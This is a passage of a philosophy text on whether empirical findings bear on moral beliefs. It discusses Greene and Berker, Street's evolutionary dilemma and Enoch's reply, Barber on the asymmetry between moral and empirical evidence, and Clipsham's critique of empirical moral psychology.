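If Greene's theory is right, people should also make fewer utilitarian judgements when they are tired, distracted or in a hurry. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined the published experiments on this and found no significant effect, even for the personal dilemmas where it ought to be clearest.

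Selim Berker, in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009), argued that brain scans would not help Greene's argument even if line 1 were true. The argument depends on line 2, which no brain scan supports. If we accept line 2, we do so by thinking about whether distance matters morally, as philosophers already did. Line 4 doesn't follow, because even if our reaction to Push responds to something irrelevant, reasoning about consequences might overlook something relevant, such as whether we are using a person as a tool.

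Greene has answered that a moral premise can be uncontroversial while the factual one is surprising. Suppose researchers find that juries are harsher towards defendants of one race. The moral premise, that race is irrelevant to guilt, is obvious, but the finding still gives us a reason to distrust the verdicts. This seems right, and Berker can accept it. Greene and Berker disagree about whether line 2 is as safe as the premise about race. It probably is if it concerns only physical contact, but it would not be if it concerned the difference between means and side effects, which is the difference Kantians care about.

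### Street's dilemma

Charles Darwin remarked that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The American philosopher Sharon Street built an argument on this kind of thought in 2006. Its target is moral realism, and it covers every moral belief that evolution has shaped, including those that seem obvious on reflection:

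1. Natural selection has had a great influence on what people value.
2. According to realists, moral truths do not depend on what anyone values.
3. Suppose that natural selection had nothing to do with these truths. Then it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to them, as if a boat had drifted to Bermuda.
4. Suppose instead that it favoured people who grasped them. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. Parents who thought they ought to care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children, whether or not the thought was true.
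5. So realists must accept either that most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken or that a poor scientific hypothesis is correct.

Street rejected line 2 rather than conclude that we know nothing about right and wrong. If moral truths depend on what we value, it is no coincidence that our values match them.

David Enoch, whose argument from deliberation appeared earlier, replies for realists that line 3 overlooks a possibility. Suppose survival is generally good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive, so their beliefs about what was good would have tended to be true, even though the truth did not cause the beliefs and the beliefs did not make anything true.

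Street objects that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Enoch can answer that we also can't show our eyes are reliable without using them. But the two cases differ somewhat, because a biologist has to mention cliffs to explain why creatures that could see them survived, but doesn't have to mention the goodness of survival to explain why creatures that valued it survived. Darwin's bees could also give Enoch's reply, starting from the premise that it is good to kill one's brothers. His reply shows that a realist's beliefs can be consistent with evolutionary biology, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether we are in the same position as the bees.

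Line 1 is also more plausible for some principles than for others. It is easy to see why natural selection would favour caring for one's children, and much harder to see why it would favour Sidgwick's principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own.

### Facts that seem to refute a moral belief

Sometimes a discovery appears to bear on a moral belief directly, and not through the person who holds it. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, gives the example of marine biologists who have found in fish the behaviour and nerve structures that go with severe pain in humans. This seems to threaten the common belief that there is nothing wrong with eating fish:

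1. It is wrong to cause unnecessary pain.
2. Eating fish causes them pain.
3. We can live happily without eating fish, so the pain is unnecessary.
4. So it is wrong to eat fish.

The biologists' evidence supports line 2 but doesn't change the principle in line 1. The same was true in the case of the surgeons who operated on babies without anaesthetic.

Other discoveries affect moral arguments through the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Hans Albert used this principle as a bridge between facts and norms. Barber, for example, says he has no duty to run for President of the United States, because only people born there can serve and he was born in Britain. If he found out that he was born in Oregon, this reason would no longer apply. His birthplace matters here only because of the principle, and facts about it are not evidence that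 the principle is true.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" needs careful handling. Suppose you promise to feed your friend's dog, then throw the only key to the house into the sea so that you can't. It would be odd to say that you have got out of your promise. We could say that you no longer have a duty to feed the dog but are to blame for being unable to, or that "ought" implies only that you could have done the thing if you had behaved properly. We choose between these by thinking about the case, and taking more measurements would not help.

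The premises that link brain science to moral conclusions are often weaker. Barber mentions neuroscientists who claim to predict which of two options a person will choose up to ten seconds before she is aware of deciding. To conclude from this that nobody is responsible for anything, we would have to assume that people are responsible only for choices that begin in consciousness, which is a contested philosophical claim, not an observation.

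### Why does morality never refute science?

Barber noticed that empirical evidence can count against moral beliefs, but not the reverse. Evidence that fish feel pain counts against the view that we may eat them, but nobody thinks that this view counts, even slightly, against the evidence that they feel pain. This is puzzling if moral beliefs are as well supported as realists say, because when two well-supported claims conflict, each is normally evidence against the other.

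People who deny there are moral truths can explain the asymmetry easily, since a claim that isn't true can't be evidence for anything. Barber, who is inclined towards realism, looks for a different explanation in an everyday case. You want a pizza and believe there is a pizzeria in the next town, so you conclude that you ought to go there. Then you vaguely remember someone saying it has closed. You would not reason that, since you ought to go, it must still be open. That argument would be circular, because your only reason for thinking you ought to go was that it was open.

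In the same way, our only reason for thinking that we may eat fish was that they don't suffer much. Barber infers that a verdict about a case gets all its support from general principles and the facts of the case. He also infers that the principles must be a priori, with no support from observation or from our verdicts about cases. If Barber is right, this is a strong argument for the rationalist view. It would also rule out reflective equilibrium as most people understand it, because that method lets verdicts support principles.

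The explanation of the asymmetry is convincing, and it correctly predicts that a verdict with independent support could be evidence about the facts. If an honest friend who knows what has happened to the dog tells you that you have done nothing wrong by going away, you could reasonably infer that somebody is feeding it.

But the explanation does not seem to require principles. Consider the verdict that the doctor must not kill the man in Room 306. When we imagine the case, we judge that *if* the facts are like this, the doctor must not do it. We could know that conditional directly, without deriving it from anything more general, and it still could not conflict with a scientific discovery, because it leaves open what the facts are. Barber objects that if our judgements about imaginary cases had independent support, so would our judgements about real ones. That is true only in the sense that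 the conditional would have independent support. We would still need observation to learn that its condition was met. So the asymmetry is good evidence that moral verdicts combine a non-empirical part with a factual part, but weak evidence that the non-empirical part consists of general principles.

### Is empirical moral psychology a mistake?

In all these arguments, psychologists discover something about moral judgement and philosophers add a moral premise. In *Does Empirical Moral Psychology Rest on a Mistake?*, Clipsham (2012) argues that the moral premises come in earlier, when we say what a moral judgement is. He criticises philosophers including Shaun Nichols, Richard Joyce and Jesse Prinz, who treat theories of moral judgement as hypotheses that experiments can test.

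Prinz uses psychological evidence to defend a form of relativism on which the truth of a moral judgement depends on the sentiments of the person who makes it. Suppose a slave-owner with no sentiment against slavery says, "Slavery is not wrong." Prinz's theory seems to imply that his statement is true. Anyone who thinks the slave-owner is mistaken has a moral reason to reject the theory, and no experiment on how feelings affect moral judgements could make that reason irrelevant. Clipsham concludes that theories like Prinz's are moral claims and should be argued for as other moral claims are. He allows that psychological evidence may bear on them, but thinks that whether it does is itself a moral question.

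This is a persuasive objection to theories about what makes moral judgements *true*, but it is less persuasive against the more modest claims that psychologists usually make. You can accept that disgust makes people's verdicts harsher, or that people with certain brain injuries are more willing to approve of Push, without committing yourself to any view about slavery or boxcars. If there is a mistake, it is to infer what would make judgements right from how people judge, and an experimenter does not have to do that.

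A rationalist can accept nearly all of this evidence, because experience can weaken an a priori belief. A mathematician, for example, becomes less sure of a theorem when she hears that colleagues have found a gap in her proof. Similarly, a philosopher who learns that her verdict about Switch depends on what she read a minute earlier should be less sure of that verdict, but she can still think that any justification people have for basic moral principles comes from reflection.

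But unlike the mathematician, the ethicist has no proof to recheck. She can only consult her intuitions again, perhaps with the cases side by side, but the ethicists in the 2015 experiment had been consulting theirs for years. She can't find out by reflection which of her intuitions are steady enough to argue from, so she may need psychologists to tell her.
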